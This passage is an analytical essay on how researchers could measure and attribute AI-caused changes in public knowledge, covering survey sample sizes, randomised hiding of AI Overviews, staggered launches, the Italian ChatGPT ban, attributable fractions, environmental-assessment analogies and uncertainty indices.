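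Different claims that support the same conclusion are more likely to add up than repetitions of one claim. Stories about ten different deaths after vaccination give a reader ten apparent reasons to worry, while reading one story ten times gives only one. The total effect also depends heavily on the direction of the errors. If 100 errors each move a belief by 0.1 points in the same direction, they move it by 10 points. If their directions are random, they typically leave it about 1 point from where it began, because the expected distance grows with the square root of the number of errors. An auditor should therefore record the direction of each error as well as the number of errors. If a model makes 100 errors about a drug's safety, overstating it in 60 and understating it in 40, the net effect is 20 errors toward overstatement.

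Even a real shift in belief may not change what anyone does. A one-point fall in average willingness to be vaccinated could mean that one person in a hundred changed their mind completely, or that everybody wavered slightly. In the second case, only people who were already close to refusing would behave differently. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from the average alone, so they should publish the whole distribution of changes and, where possible, follow up on what people did.

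Surveys are too small to detect most of the effects that small errors might have on beliefs. An experiment needs about 39,000 people in each group to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a change of one percentage point in the answers to a yes-or-no question. To detect a change of a tenth of a point, it needs nearly 4 million in each group. Asking each person many questions reduces these numbers, but not to the few hundred participants of a typical psychology study.

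Online platforms can run experiments of that size. Athey, Grabarz and colleagues (2022), in *Digital Public Health Interventions at Scale*, pooled 819 randomised experiments on about $40 million of pro-vaccine advertising on Facebook and Instagram. The campaigns shifted stated beliefs by close to 1 percent on average. These were professional campaigns in people's real feeds, yet they had no more effect than a single debunked falsehood did in Allen, Watts and Rand's survey. Alarming messages may well persuade better than reassuring ones, but surveys may also exaggerate the effect of a headline that people would be free to ignore in their feeds.

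The most informative experiment on AI answers would hide AI overviews from a random group of users for several months, then quiz users with and without overviews on the subjects they had searched for. Agarwal and Sen have already randomised overviews to measure clicks. A quiz would show whether overviews leave users knowing less or more.

Repeating the quiz would also show how the effects combine. If they add up, the gap between the groups will keep widening throughout the experiment. If they saturate, the gap will open in the first weeks and then stay level. The researchers could test whether the effects fade by switching overviews off for everyone and seeing whether the gap closes. They could also vary how often people see particular claims, as Fazio, Pillai and Patel did in *The effects of repetition on belief in naturalistic settings* when they sent people trivia by text message over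 15 days, some of it once and some 16 times.

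## Can a change in a whole population's knowledge be detected and traced to AI?

To tell whether a whole country knows less than it did before chatbots, researchers need a measure of knowledge that stays the same for years and a way to separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed in that time. An experiment that hid AI summaries from some users and then quizzed everyone would show only how the summaries affect the people who read them. Researchers have most of the necessary measures and methods but have seldom combined them. The best comparisons so far measured clicks, website visits or programming, while the studies that tested knowledge were mostly short.

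### What a survey should ask

The obvious measure is a quiz that asks the same factual questions year after year. The American General Social Survey has repeated some science questions this way since 2006, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms. People learn these facts at school, so few are likely to pick up a wrong answer from a chatbot. A quiz meant to detect the effect of AI errors needs to ask about things people look up, such as tax thresholds, drug doses and voting deadlines.

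Respondents can also ask a chatbot for the answers, which would raise scores even if nobody had learned anything. Researchers already screen for related problems. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, had a language model flag written answers that looked AI-generated. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes a survey that used a hidden instruction to expose automated respondents and caught three. Neither check would detect a person who looks up a date on their phone and enters it themselves.

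The quiz should also ask how sure people are of their answers, because people who are wrong are probably less likely to check when they feel certain. If people are 80 percent sure on average but right only 65 percent of the time, they are overconfident by 15 points.

Trust is easy to ask about in a survey, but the answers are misleading on their own. In Gallup's long-running American poll, trust in the mass media fell from about 70 percent in the 1970s to 28 percent in 2025, and most of that fall came before ChatGPT. Average trust can also fall because people have become better at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones. Suppose 70 percent of people trust a reliable source and 50 percent trust an unreliable one, and a year later the figures are 60 and 20 percent. Average trust has dropped from 60 to 40 percent, but the gap between the sources has doubled. A survey therefore has to ask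 about named sources whose reliability somebody has checked.

Agreement on basic facts can also be a misleading measure of knowledge. If 60 percent of people know the right date and the rest are spread evenly over four wrong ones, two people picked at random give the same answer 40 percent of the time. If everybody who is wrong gives the same wrong date, they agree 52 percent of the time, although no more people are right. If people's wrong answers converged like this and increasingly matched those of popular chatbots, AI would be a more likely source, though the chatbots might have learned the mistake from people.

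### How large the survey has to be

To detect a fall in the share of people who answer a question correctly, from *p₁* to *p₂*, each wave of a survey needs

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²*

people. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall. For a fall from 60 to 59 percent, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4819 / 0.0001, or about 38,000 people in each wave. A survey of 3,000 people, closer to the usual size, would reliably detect only falls of about 3.5 points.

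Asking more questions helps. With *k* questions, and a correlation of *ρ* between a person's answers to any two of them, the required sample shrinks to

*n × [1 + (k − 1) × ρ] / k*

With 20 questions and a correlation of 0.1, about 5,500 people are enough to detect a one-point fall in the average score. But 20 questions cover very little of what people ask AI about, and the average could stay level while knowledge of other subjects declined. I would instead write a bank of a thousand questions and give each person a random 20. Testing the same people in both waves would further reduce the number of people needed, although some would look up the answers after the first quiz.

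### Hiding AI Overviews at random

A large enough survey can detect a decline but can't identify its cause. The cleanest way to do that is to randomize who gets AI answers. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, did this with 1,065 Americans who installed a browser extension for two weeks. For 374 of them, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the space. Another 396 saw Google as usual. More than 95 percent of both groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

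The 38 percent fall in clicks on ordinary results comes from comparing these two groups, though the researchers give the figure as 39.8 percent in a later summary. They also sent 295 people to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, but many uninstalled the extension or found ways around it. Those who stayed were no longer a random group, so Agarwal and Sen treat the AI Mode result as exploratory.

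The study measured how satisfied people were with Google but reports no test of what they knew. A quiz would be simple to add, but a general one would probably find no effect. People in the ordinary group made about 98 searches each, and overviews appeared on roughly 42 percent of searches in the study, or about 41 overviews per person. If 9 percent of overviews were wrong, as in Oumi's trivia test, hiding them spared each person about four wrong answers and withheld about 37 right ones. Even a quiz on the subjects each person had searched for could detect only a difference of about four points or more, if all 770 people answered 20 questions each.

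Random assignment also has a limit that matters more for chatbots than for search summaries. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) explains that random assignment identifies the effect of being assigned to a conversation, not the effect of the conversation that takes place. In the paper's example, a therapist and an internet troll are both assigned to a rude chatbot. They will have very different conversations because each helps to create their own. The same problem arises when an analyst compares people whose chatbot made many errors with people whose chatbot made few. People who ask obscure or vague questions get more errors, and they may also differ in what they already knew.

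### Launches that reach some countries first

Google introduced AI Overviews in some countries before others, so researchers can compare the two groups. The usual method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in countries without overviews from the change in countries with them. If quiz scores fell from 60 to 58 percent in a country with overviews and from 60 to 59 percent in one without, the estimated effect would be a fall of one percentage point. The method assumes that scores would have changed by the same amount in both countries if neither had overviews.

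*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) uses the staggered release of Google's AI Overviews to estimate their effect on Wikipedia traffic. Overviews became standard for American users in May 2024 but did not begin to reach the European Union until early 2025. The paper compares search visits to about 500,000 English articles with visits to their German versions, then repeats the comparison with French. By the end of 2024, English visits had fallen by 5.45 percent relative to German and 4.82 percent relative to French.

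Xu and colleagues cite this research for a fall of about 15 percent, but the October 2026 version reports only a third of that. If corrections fall in proportion to visits, the smaller fall would eventually raise the number of uncorrected errors on Wikipedia by about 6 percent instead of 18. The effect on individual readers may still be substantial. About 40 percent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so if American readers accounted for the whole fall, their search visits dropped by about 14 percent.

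Visits are also a poor measure of knowledge, because a reader who skips Wikipedia may learn the same fact from the overview. Measuring knowledge this way would take far more data than the simple before-and-after survey, because sampling error affects four averages instead of two. For a single question, detecting a one-point effect takes about 76,000 people per country in each wave, or roughly 300,000 interviews in total.

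The chance to compare countries with and without Google's AI answers has also mostly passed. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) reports that Google showed these answers in seven countries in 2024 and 229 in 2025. France, Turkey, Iran, China and Cuba were among the few left out, and they are not a typical comparison group. French users who don't see AI answers on Google can still use a chatbot.

Even the date when exposure to AI began can be unclear. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) compares ordinary Reddit forums with adult ones before and after August 2024, when AI overviews expanded internationally. But Americans had been seeing overviews since May, so the "before" period already included some exposure. The estimated rise in comments on the ordinary forums, relative to the adult ones, was about 10 percent with May as the start date and larger with August.

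A staggered launch can show that people's behaviour changed while the outcome that matters did not. The petition site Change.org launched its AI writing tool later in Australia, New Zealand and India than in other countries. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used this delay to analyse 279,131 petitions and found that the tool changed how people wrote petitions but not how successful the petitions were. Similarly, AI may greatly change how people look things up without changing how much they know.

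### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

A temporary ban allows the reverse comparison. Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT on 31 March 2023 and allowed it again on 28 April. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues explain that the ban is useful to economists because the regulator acted over personal data and gave no warning, so its decision was unrelated to the economic effects they wanted to study.

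*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, where ChatGPT was banned, and other European countries. In the first analysis, Italian output fell by about half for two business days and then recovered. Further analysis overturned this result. The ban had no systematic effect on experienced programmers' total output, and less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better work. Researchers can observe the effects of a single sudden event only once, and how they choose to analyse it can reverse the result.

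These studies measured programming and financial markets. A knowledge quiz would have been harder to interpret, because four weeks without one chatbot would not erase existing false beliefs or clean up pages already published. Some Italians also seem to have adapted to the ban quickly. A ban can show the effect of losing a tool for a month, which may be very different from the effect of having used it for years.

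### Browsing records joined to quizzes

Another design follows individuals, recording what they read online and testing what they know. The German research institute GESIS holds data from a study that did this in Germany and the United States between 2017 and 2019, using repeated surveys and tracking software on computers and phones. The study ended three years before ChatGPT's release, so its data can serve only as a baseline.

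Records of people's exposure to AI answers have to be detailed. *Beyond Surveys* tracked web use in five democracies for three months around Russia's invasion of Ukraine, an event that people could not have learned about beforehand. It tested how well different measures of news reading predicted what people knew about the invasion, and it stresses the difference between visiting a news site and reading an article about Ukraine. For AI, the equivalent is recording which answers people saw as well as whether they opened a chatbot.

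Newer browsing data mostly don't include a test of what people know. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) uses commercial records of American households from 2021 to 2024, covering the same households before and after they started using AI. Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (2025) reports that about six in ten of the 900 adults it tracked for a month saw a search page with an AI summary. If Pew had also asked them a factual question, it could have compared the share of correct answers among those who saw a summary and those who did not, but it could have reliably detected only a difference of at least about nine percentage points.

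Even a clear gap would not show that AI had caused it. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) makes the same point about its own browsing data, which are observational. People who ask more questions see more summaries, and they may also be better informed to begin with. Testing the same people repeatedly accounts for lasting differences between them but not temporary ones. For example, somebody who has just been diagnosed with diabetes will see many AI answers about it and learn a lot from their doctor in the same month. The open-source software in *GESIS Surf* (2026) should at least make long-running panels easier for universities to set up.

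### When people who never use AI are affected too

Most of these designs compare people who are more exposed to AI with people who are less exposed, so they miss any effect that both groups share. Suppose AI lowers its users' average quiz score from 60 to 57 percent, and everyone else's from 60 to 58 because they read web pages that repeat its errors and talk to people who use it. If half the population uses AI, the overall average has fallen by 2.5 points, but a comparison of users with non-users shows a gap of only one point.

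Agarwal and Sen's experiment would have the same limitation if it included a quiz, because hiding overviews doesn't remove AI text from the web pages listed below them. Difference-in-differences includes effects that spread within a country but misses those that cross borders. The Italian ban didn't change existing web pages. Comparing the present with a baseline from before ChatGPT would include all of AI's effects, but also those of the pandemic, changes in schooling and social media.

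*Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) presents evidence that AI can also make beliefs more accurate across a network of people. If the improvement reaches non-users, comparing them with users would understate the benefit.

*The silent accumulation* (Šucha, 2026) argues that many low-risk AI systems may together wear down people's attention and judgement. Šucha proposes recording how often, how long and how intensively people use AI, how many systems they use, and at what age. Šucha calls the population-level effects speculative and lists results that would weaken the case, such as finding no difference in attention between populations with different exposure. That test is fair only if the less exposed population has escaped most of the effect. Otherwise, finding no difference could mean either that AI is harmless or that it has affected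 both populations equally.

### The share of false beliefs that AI causes

If researchers do establish an effect, they can express it as an attributable fraction, a measure that epidemiologists use for causes of disease. It is the share of cases that would vanish without the exposure:

*attributable fraction = (actual rate − rate without the exposure) / actual rate*

Suppose 15 percent of AI users hold a certain false belief, compared with 10 percent of non-users, and half the population uses AI. The overall rate is 12.5 percent. If everyone's rate would be 10 percent without AI, the attributable fraction, meaning the share of cases due to AI, is 2.5 / 12.5, or 20 percent. But if AI has also raised the rate among non-users, and everyone's rate would be 8 percent without it, the fraction is 4.5 / 12.5, or 36 percent.

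Fractions for different causes can add up to more than one. Imagine 100 hunters who have the wrong opening date:

| Why they are wrong | Hunters |
|---|---|
| An AI summary gave the wrong date, and the local paper that printed the right one has closed | 40 |
| The AI summary alone | 20 |
| The paper's closure alone | 20 |
| Other reasons | 20 |

The 40 hunters in the first row got the date wrong only because both causes were present, so removing either would have left them with the right date. Of the 100 hunters, 60 would have been right without the AI summary, and 60 would have been right if the newspaper had stayed open. Each cause has an attributable fraction of 60 percent, and the two add up to 120 percent because the same 40 hunters are counted in both. An attributable fraction is an estimate of the effect of removing one cause while the others stay in place. A regulator can't use it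 to divide up blame, or add the fractions for AI, social media and newspaper closures to get the size of the problem.

The calculation also works when AI reduces false beliefs. If half the population uses AI, and 8 percent of users hold the false belief compared with 10 percent of non-users, the overall rate is 9 percent. AI has then prevented one in ten of the false beliefs people would otherwise hold.

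### Evidence that AI improves knowledge

Several randomised trials have found that people learn from AI. In trials by the UK AI Security Institute, people researched political issues such as immigration and climate change with either a chatbot or a search engine. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports that both groups came to believe true statements more and false ones less, by almost the same amount. The chatbot users finished 6 to 10 percent sooner. Telling the chatbot to flatter or persuade people made no detectable difference. *AI chatbots and political learning* (Taylor and Richey) reports a similar result from two American experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people who had no help, but not substantially more than people who used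 Google.

AI may improve people's knowledge only while they can use it. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave 1,463 California voters either the official guide to the November 2024 ballot measures or a chatbot that drew on the same guide. The chatbot group did 18 percent better on in-depth questions and was about half as likely to be highly confident in a wrong answer. A week later, when the voters took a similar quiz without the guide or the chatbot, the two groups scored the same. A national survey could test people both with and without AI to separate what they remember from what they can find out.

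*Althea* (2026) found a sharper contrast in a two-wave study of fact-checking. One group used a chatbot, another did its own searches, and a control group read unrelated news. The table shows the share of correct judgements, with each group's lead over the control group in brackets.

| Group | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, summary mode | 84.0% (+24.9) | 57.5% (+8.2) |
| Own search | 73.2% (+14.1) | 77.1% (+27.8) |
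| Control | 59.1% | 49.3% |

The chatbot users started well ahead but lost most of their lead, while those who had searched for themselves roughly doubled theirs. The chatbot users' confidence fell along with their accuracy. A month-long study, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), also found that AI lowered belief in false stories without building a lasting ability to spot them, but with 67 participants, it was too small to detect a modest gain.

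The largest measured improvements come from conversations designed to debunk conspiracy theories. In the newer of two experiments by Costello and colleagues, believers rated their confidence in a theory from 0 to 100. Their ratings fell by 14.6 points after a conversation about the theory and by 1.4 points after one about an unrelated topic. Among people who had leaned towards believing, 23 percent ended up leaning against, compared with 1.5 percent after the unrelated conversations.

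The other experiment suggests that the AI persuaded people mainly through facts. Confidence fell by 10.9 points in ordinary debunking conversations but by only 3.8 when the AI had to persuade without evidence or argument. Shortening the AI's replies, or warning people that it would try to change their minds, made no clear difference, though the comparisons could not reliably detect differences smaller than six or seven points.

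These benefits should be scaled down in the same way as the harms. The researchers measured belief straight after the conversation and had told the AI to debunk the theory, which few believers would ask a chatbot to do. If one believer in a hundred had such a conversation, the 13-point advantage would lower average confidence among believers by about 0.13 points. A survey would be as unlikely to detect that improvement as an equally small harm.

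## Can the measurements be combined into one estimate of harm?

The measurements can be combined into an estimate of harm to public knowledge on a single topic, though a very uncertain one. Researchers can roughly estimate how often AI answers are wrong, how many people read them, how far one reading shifts a belief and how long the shift lasts. They can combine these figures using methods from environmental assessment, which deals with similarly different measurements when ships, fertiliser and warm water all affect the same stretch of sea. Adding topics together is harder, because somebody has to decide how many wrong museum dates are as bad as one wrong drug dose.

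### Translating the method

Someone assessing a river might choose its trout as the valued component. In an assessment of misinformation, it could be parents' knowledge of safe painkiller doses for children. The other parts of the method also have counterparts in such an assessment.

| | In a river | In public knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Stressors | Sediment, warm water | Search summaries that omit an age limit, AI-written health pages, deliberately false posts |
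| Intensity | Sediment per litre | Misleading answers seen per parent per month |
| Vulnerability | How badly trout tolerate sediment | How little a group of parents can check |
| Boundary | The stretch the trout use | A language and a health system, since products differ between countries |
| Other contributors | Mines, logging | Relatives, forums, out-of-date leaflets |

The valued component needs a more precise definition than the table gives. *Conceptualization*, a chapter from a Cambridge University Press book on regulating cumulative environmental harm, points out that "clean water" can mean a river fit for swimming, a supply that meets drinking standards, or a lake clear enough to attract tourists. "Knowledge of doses" is just as ambiguous. AI might increase the share of parents who can find the right dose within five minutes while reducing the share who remember it.

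Environmental practitioners haven't settled such questions either. *The challenges and opportunities in cumulative effects assessment* compared practice in California, British Columbia, Queensland and New Zealand. Practitioners defined an impact differently, so they differed over baselines, scale and what counts as significant.

Vulnerability is also hard to convert into an estimate of harm, because the people least able to check an AI answer may not be the ones who see the most answers. Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026), in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, borrow a distinction from air pollution research. Personal exposure is direct use of AI, such as asking a chatbot about a child's fever. Ambient exposure reaches people through institutions and other people, whether or not they use AI. In the paper's analysis of a survey of 1,163 American adults, 73 percent of those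 without a high school diploma rarely or never used AI, compared with 41 percent of those with at least a bachelor's degree.

If education is a reasonable indicator of whether people check AI answers, which is uncertain, analysts have to multiply exposure by vulnerability within each education group and then average the results. Suppose half of parents see ten AI answers a month and have a vulnerability of 0.2, while the other half see two and have a vulnerability of 0.8. The groups score 2 and 1.6, an average of 1.8. Multiplying the average exposure by the average vulnerability gives 6 × 0.5 = 3, which is too high by two thirds.

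### AI as a contaminant

Šucha takes the comparison with pollution further, likening "low-risk" AI systems to lead, which people once considered safe at low levels. These systems individually fall below the thresholds for strict regulation. The framework has five dimensions of exposure: frequency, duration, intensity, diversity of systems and stage of life. Intensity is how actively a system shapes a person's thinking, for instance by tailoring what they see.

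Šucha then sets out additive, synergistic and threshold models of how exposures accumulate, all familiar from environmental assessment. A synergistic effect might occur if a chatbot gave a parent a wrong dose and a search summary seemed to confirm it. A threshold might exist if parents tolerated many conflicting answers before they stopped trusting any published dose.

Experiments on repeated claims suggest that Šucha's three models need a fourth, in which the total harm is less than the sum of the harms each viewing would do alone, because later viewings add much less than the first. For repetitions of one error, this model is better supported than any of the other three.

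Nobody has tested Šucha's framework as a whole, and the journal published it as "Hypothesis and Theory". It lists five areas of possible damage: attention, emotional dependence, social connection, decision-making and identity. The evidence is strongest for decision-making, where studies have linked heavy use of satellite navigation to poorer spatial memory. For attention, Šucha reports mostly small correlations and mixed results from attempts to repeat a well-known smartphone experiment. Much of this research concerns digital technology in general.

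The framework's five areas do not include factual knowledge, so anyone using it to measure epistemic harm would have to add a factual quiz. Dependence on AI for decisions comes closest, since it could weaken people's ability to find out what is true. Šucha proposes tracking the five areas with standard psychological tests, added where possible to existing programmes such as the European Social Survey and the PISA school assessments.

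Šucha's plan for testing begins with up to three years of baseline monitoring, to see whether cumulative exposure predicts differences between people that demographics don't explain. Šucha accepts that the case for intensive regulation weakens if exposure doesn't predict them. But a positive result would not show that AI caused the differences, since people who already struggle to concentrate may use AI more. Šucha also suggests simulating populations to avoid waiting decades for data. The results would depend mostly on the simulation's assumptions, and Šucha agrees that they would need checking against real outcomes.

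### An estimate for one topic

For a single topic, an analyst can multiply along the chain from errors to effects:

*harm = exposures × error rate × belief change per error × persistence × stakes*

The analyst then subtracts the same product, calculated for what people would otherwise have read. "Belief change" is the number of new false beliefs per wrong answer read. Persistence is how long such a belief lasts on average, and stakes are the harm done per year of holding it. All the inputs below are invented.

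| Invented input | AI answers | What parents would otherwise have read |
|---|---|---|
| Exposures in a year | 10 million | 6 million |
| Error rate | 5% | 8% |
| New false beliefs per error read | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Persistence | 0.5 years | 0.5 years |
| Harmful doses per year of false belief | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Harmful doses caused | 200 | 96 |

The net harm is 104 harmful doses. In this example, AI answers are more accurate than web pages but cause more harm, because more parents read them and fewer doubt them.

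This calculation leaves out the benefit of correct answers. Suppose that 4 in every 100 correct AI answers replace a parent's false belief with a true one, and that 2 in every 100 correct web pages do the same. AI answers then create 100,000 false beliefs and remove 380,000, while the alternatives create 48,000 and remove about 110,000. AI therefore leaves roughly 218,000 fewer false beliefs than the alternatives would. If those beliefs would also have lasted half a year, AI prevents about 435 harmful doses.

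Counting only errors can therefore get the sign of the effect wrong. If accurate web pages always correct half as many people as accurate AI answers, the two sides balance when about 0.8% of accurate AI answers correct somebody. The rate could easily be that low for a subject most parents already understand, so the analyst has to find out what people believed before they asked.

### How uncertainty multiplies

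Suppose each of the five factors could be three times too high or three times too low. If all five were too low at once, the true harm would be 3⁵, or 243 times the estimate. That is very unlikely if the factors are independent, because some will be too high and others too low. EFSA, the European Union's food safety agency, gives a rule for such cases in its guidance on uncertainty. It treats the logarithm of each factor as following a bell curve, then combines the spreads by taking the square root of the sum of their squares:

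*combined factor = exp(√[(ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + … + (ln f₅)²])*

Five factors of 3 combine to 3 raised to the power √5, or about 12. If each factor-of-3 range has a 95 percent chance of containing the true value, so does the factor-of-12 range. The 200 harmful doses from AI answers could then be from about 17 to 2,300.

The top of that range is about 136 times the bottom, above Mengesha and colleagues' limit of 100. *Evaluating and Expressing Uncertainty in Hazard Characterization*, guidance on the chemical safety site INCHEM, is more permissive. It recommends giving decision-makers both ends of the range and asking "Do we know enough?" for the decision at hand. Seventeen harmful doses may be enough to justify a cheap warning beside every children's dose, but the range is far too wide to justify stopping chatbots from answering medical questions.

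Both ends of the range also help to set priorities. If two topics have the same worst-case estimate of harm but one has a much higher best-case estimate, that one probably deserves action first, while the other deserves more research.

One very uncertain factor can make the combined estimate as uncertain as five moderately uncertain ones. If analysts know four factors to within a factor of 1.5 but the fifth only to within a factor of 10, the combined uncertainty is again about a factor of 12. Measuring the first four more precisely would barely help, but narrowing the fifth to within a factor of 3 would reduce the combined uncertainty to about a factor of 4.

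The factor of 12 also depends heavily on the errors in the five inputs being independent. If one team guesses all five and tends to be alarmist, its errors will mostly be in the same direction. A correlation of only 0.3 between each pair raises the factor to about 38. EFSA's method can include correlations, but somebody has to estimate them, and according to its guidance, analysts often leave them out of computer simulations.

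Persistence and stakes are the same in both columns of the example, so a mistake in either changes the size of the net estimate but not its sign. A regulator may therefore be able to learn whether AI answers are better than the alternatives long before anyone knows how many children they affect. An experiment that hid the answers from some people and then quizzed everybody would measure the difference in false beliefs directly, without separate estimates of error rates and belief change.

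### Where the analogy breaks down

Environmental bookkeeping works fairly well for information. An analyst can start from what is worth protecting, list every contributor and set a baseline. But the pollution budget and the hazard index apply badly to information because they rely on properties that errors don't have.

Errors aren't conserved the way phosphorus is. If ten kilograms of phosphorus enter a lake and two flow out, eight are still in the water or the mud, so inspectors can check what farms report against what the lake contains. But a thousand websites can copy one incorrect dose without using it up, and an error nobody reads has no effect on belief. Regulators can't sensibly divide a permitted total of errors among companies when copying and readership matter more than how many errors each company produced.

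Errors can also be much easier to remove than phosphorus, because a better model may correct millions of later answers at once. But the correction doesn't reach parents who have already read the wrong dose.

Unlike trout in a polluted river, readers can also learn that a source has misled them and leave it. Šucha acknowledges that conscious choice makes using AI different from passive contamination. But choice protects only people who notice the errors, and it offers little protection against ambient exposure.

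More exposure may not even mean more harm. Parikh and colleagues suggest that moderate use of AI could be beneficial and extreme use harmful. A parent who occasionally asks a chatbot a question may fill a gap in their knowledge, while one who asks it about everything may lose the ability to recognise a bad answer. The ocean index can't represent this pattern, because doubling the intensity of a stressor always doubles its contribution. AI exposure also changes whenever a company updates its model, whereas phosphorus has the same chemistry every year. An experiment on last year's chatbot may therefore not predict well the effects of this year's.

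Finally, the hazard index needs a reference level, and there is no agreed safe level of false information to use. Governments can still regulate without one. Šucha notes that there is no known safe level of lead in children's blood, and governments limit lead anyway. But zero is a sensible goal for lead because lead does a child no good, whereas the only sure way to eliminate wrong answers is to give no answers, which would eliminate the useful ones too.

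*Conceptualization* argues that laws should separate choosing an acceptable limit from measuring current conditions, since the limit depends on values. A survey might show that 4 percent of parents are wrong about the dose. Whether that is too many depends on what it would cost to reduce the number and who would pay.

### A single index

To cover more than one topic, regulators could combine the measurements into an index, convert them into money or publish several indicators side by side. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), from the OECD and the European Commission, quotes a description of two camps. "Aggregators" believe a single number can be meaningful and is extremely useful for attracting the attention of journalists and politicians. "Non-aggregators" would stop at a good set of indicators, because they consider the weights in any index arbitrary.

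*The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* (Zhang and Zhang, 2025) proposes an Information Pollution Index with four parts: the share of attention that goes to low-quality content, the loss of social welfare, the decline of trust, and the gap between AI's ability to generate text and detectors' ability to catch it. The index weights each part in proportion to how much a small change in that part would affect welfare.

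That is a principled way to set weights, but it requires knowing how each part affects welfare, which is much of what the index was meant to measure. In practice, Zhang and Zhang still recommend using expert judgement, along with theory and data, to set the weights. Their practical measure of welfare loss also relies on negative feedback from users, weighted by severity, so it would miss most diffuse harm, as complaints do.

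The index has worked only in a simulation, with 100 content producers and 300 consumers. Its correlation with welfare was −0.84, partly because lost welfare is one of the index's components. The correlation was weaker under six alternative sets of weights, with a magnitude between 0.49 and 0.71.

| Simulated policy | Welfare | Pollution | Trust | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.05 | 0.774 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
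| Tax on low-quality content | 78.68 | 0.663 | 0.323 | 0.654 |
| Subsidy for checking | 79.29 | 0.612 | 0.236 | 0.634 |
| Joint policy | 79.82 | 0.753 | 0.272 | 0.636 |
| Technical measures | 79.34 | 0.596 | 0.277 | 0.622 |

A lower index is supposed to mean a healthier system, but the subsidy lowered the index even though trust fell by about a quarter. The joint policy produced the highest welfare but ranked only third on the index.

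Different weights can also reverse a ranking. In a simpler index made only of pollution and lost trust (1 minus the trust score), the subsidy ranks above the tax if pollution gets more than about 63 percent of the weight, and below it otherwise. Whoever sets the weights can therefore decide which policy ranks higher, and a company with a good record on pollution would have a reason to lobby for a high pollution weight, such as 70 percent.

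An index with fixed weights is still useful for tracking one country over time, as the ocean index was for tracking the sea. It is also easier to report than twenty separate trends.

### A price

If harm is estimated in money, a regulator can compare it with the cost of a rule, which an index doesn't allow. Economists would also need a price to set a tax equal to the damage a product does. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI firms don't bear the full social cost of their products, partly because diffuse effects are hard to trace and price.

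One approach is to add up the costs, as the Council of Canadian Academies' *Fault Lines* (2023) did for COVID-19 misinformation in Canada. ScienceUpFirst's *The cost of misinformation* explains that over 2.35 million more people could have been vaccinated by the end of November 2021 if misinformation had not led them to think the pandemic was a hoax or exaggerated. The Council estimates that this would have prevented 198,000 cases, 13,000 hospital admissions and 2,800 deaths, and saved $299 million in hospital costs.

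The total leaves out doctors' fees, outpatient care, long COVID and lost wages, so the Council calls it conservative. It also puts no dollar value on the deaths. If a government values preventing a death at $5 million, the 2,800 deaths add $14 billion, about 47 times the hospital costs. But some people who called the pandemic a hoax would have refused the vaccine anyway, and counting them makes the estimate too high. The method also needs an outcome that can be counted, such as hospital bills, which a false belief about history doesn't produce.

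Another approach is to find out what people would pay to avoid misinformation. Assenza, Cardaci and Huber (2024), in *Fake News*, gave 2,413 American adults a hypothetical $1,000 to divide between consumer goods, health insurance and "misinformation insurance", a service such as fact-checking. Participants also judged whether 20 headlines were accurate, and half of them learned their score after the first ten. On average, participants overestimated their ability to do this. Those who learned they had done worse than they thought became willing to pay more for this insurance.

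This result makes diffuse harm harder to price, because the people who are least aware that they are misinformed will offer the least to prevent it. Telling everyone their score before asking what they would pay would help. But the money was hypothetical, and people often promise more in surveys than they would spend. Their answers also reflect what they would pay to protect themselves, which may leave out the benefit to others of having well-informed neighbours.

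Šucha hopes to repeat the success of a 1997 study that valued the services of the world's ecosystems at $33 trillion a year, when the world's total income was $18 trillion. Šucha suggests that attention, trust and independent judgement are probably worth several percent of global GDP, but gives no calculation. Even a sound estimate of their total value would be of little use to a regulator, who needs to know how much of that value a particular product destroys.

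### Separate indicators

A set of separate indicators avoids the arguments over weights and prices, and makes it easier to see what needs fixing. In Halpern and colleagues' ocean study, for example, the combined impact score rose in the coastal waters of just over 85 percent of countries, mainly because of climate change. But 53 percent of countries reduced at least three of the five kinds of commercial fishing pressure. A fisheries minister who saw only the combined score might have abandoned a policy that was working.

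The drawback of reporting indicators separately is that people can pick the one they like. Suppose the error rate of AI answers falls by 40 percent while the number of times people read them doubles. The company will advertise the lower error rate, and its critics will point to the increase in reading. Multiplying the two shows that people now see 20 percent more errors. This requires no value judgement, because the number of errors people see depends on both the error rate and how many answers they read.

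Combining drug doses with election dates requires a value judgement, as does combining false beliefs with lost trust. A regulator could therefore multiply along the chain within each topic and publish each result separately, as a range in that topic's own unit. Trust would have its own indicator, and prices would appear only for topics with countable outcomes, such as hospital admissions. Politicians would still have to decide whether a hundred harmful doses matter more than ten thousand missed voting deadlines, but they would have to do so openly instead of leaving the decision to whoever chose the weights.

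## What can regulators require companies to measure and disclose?

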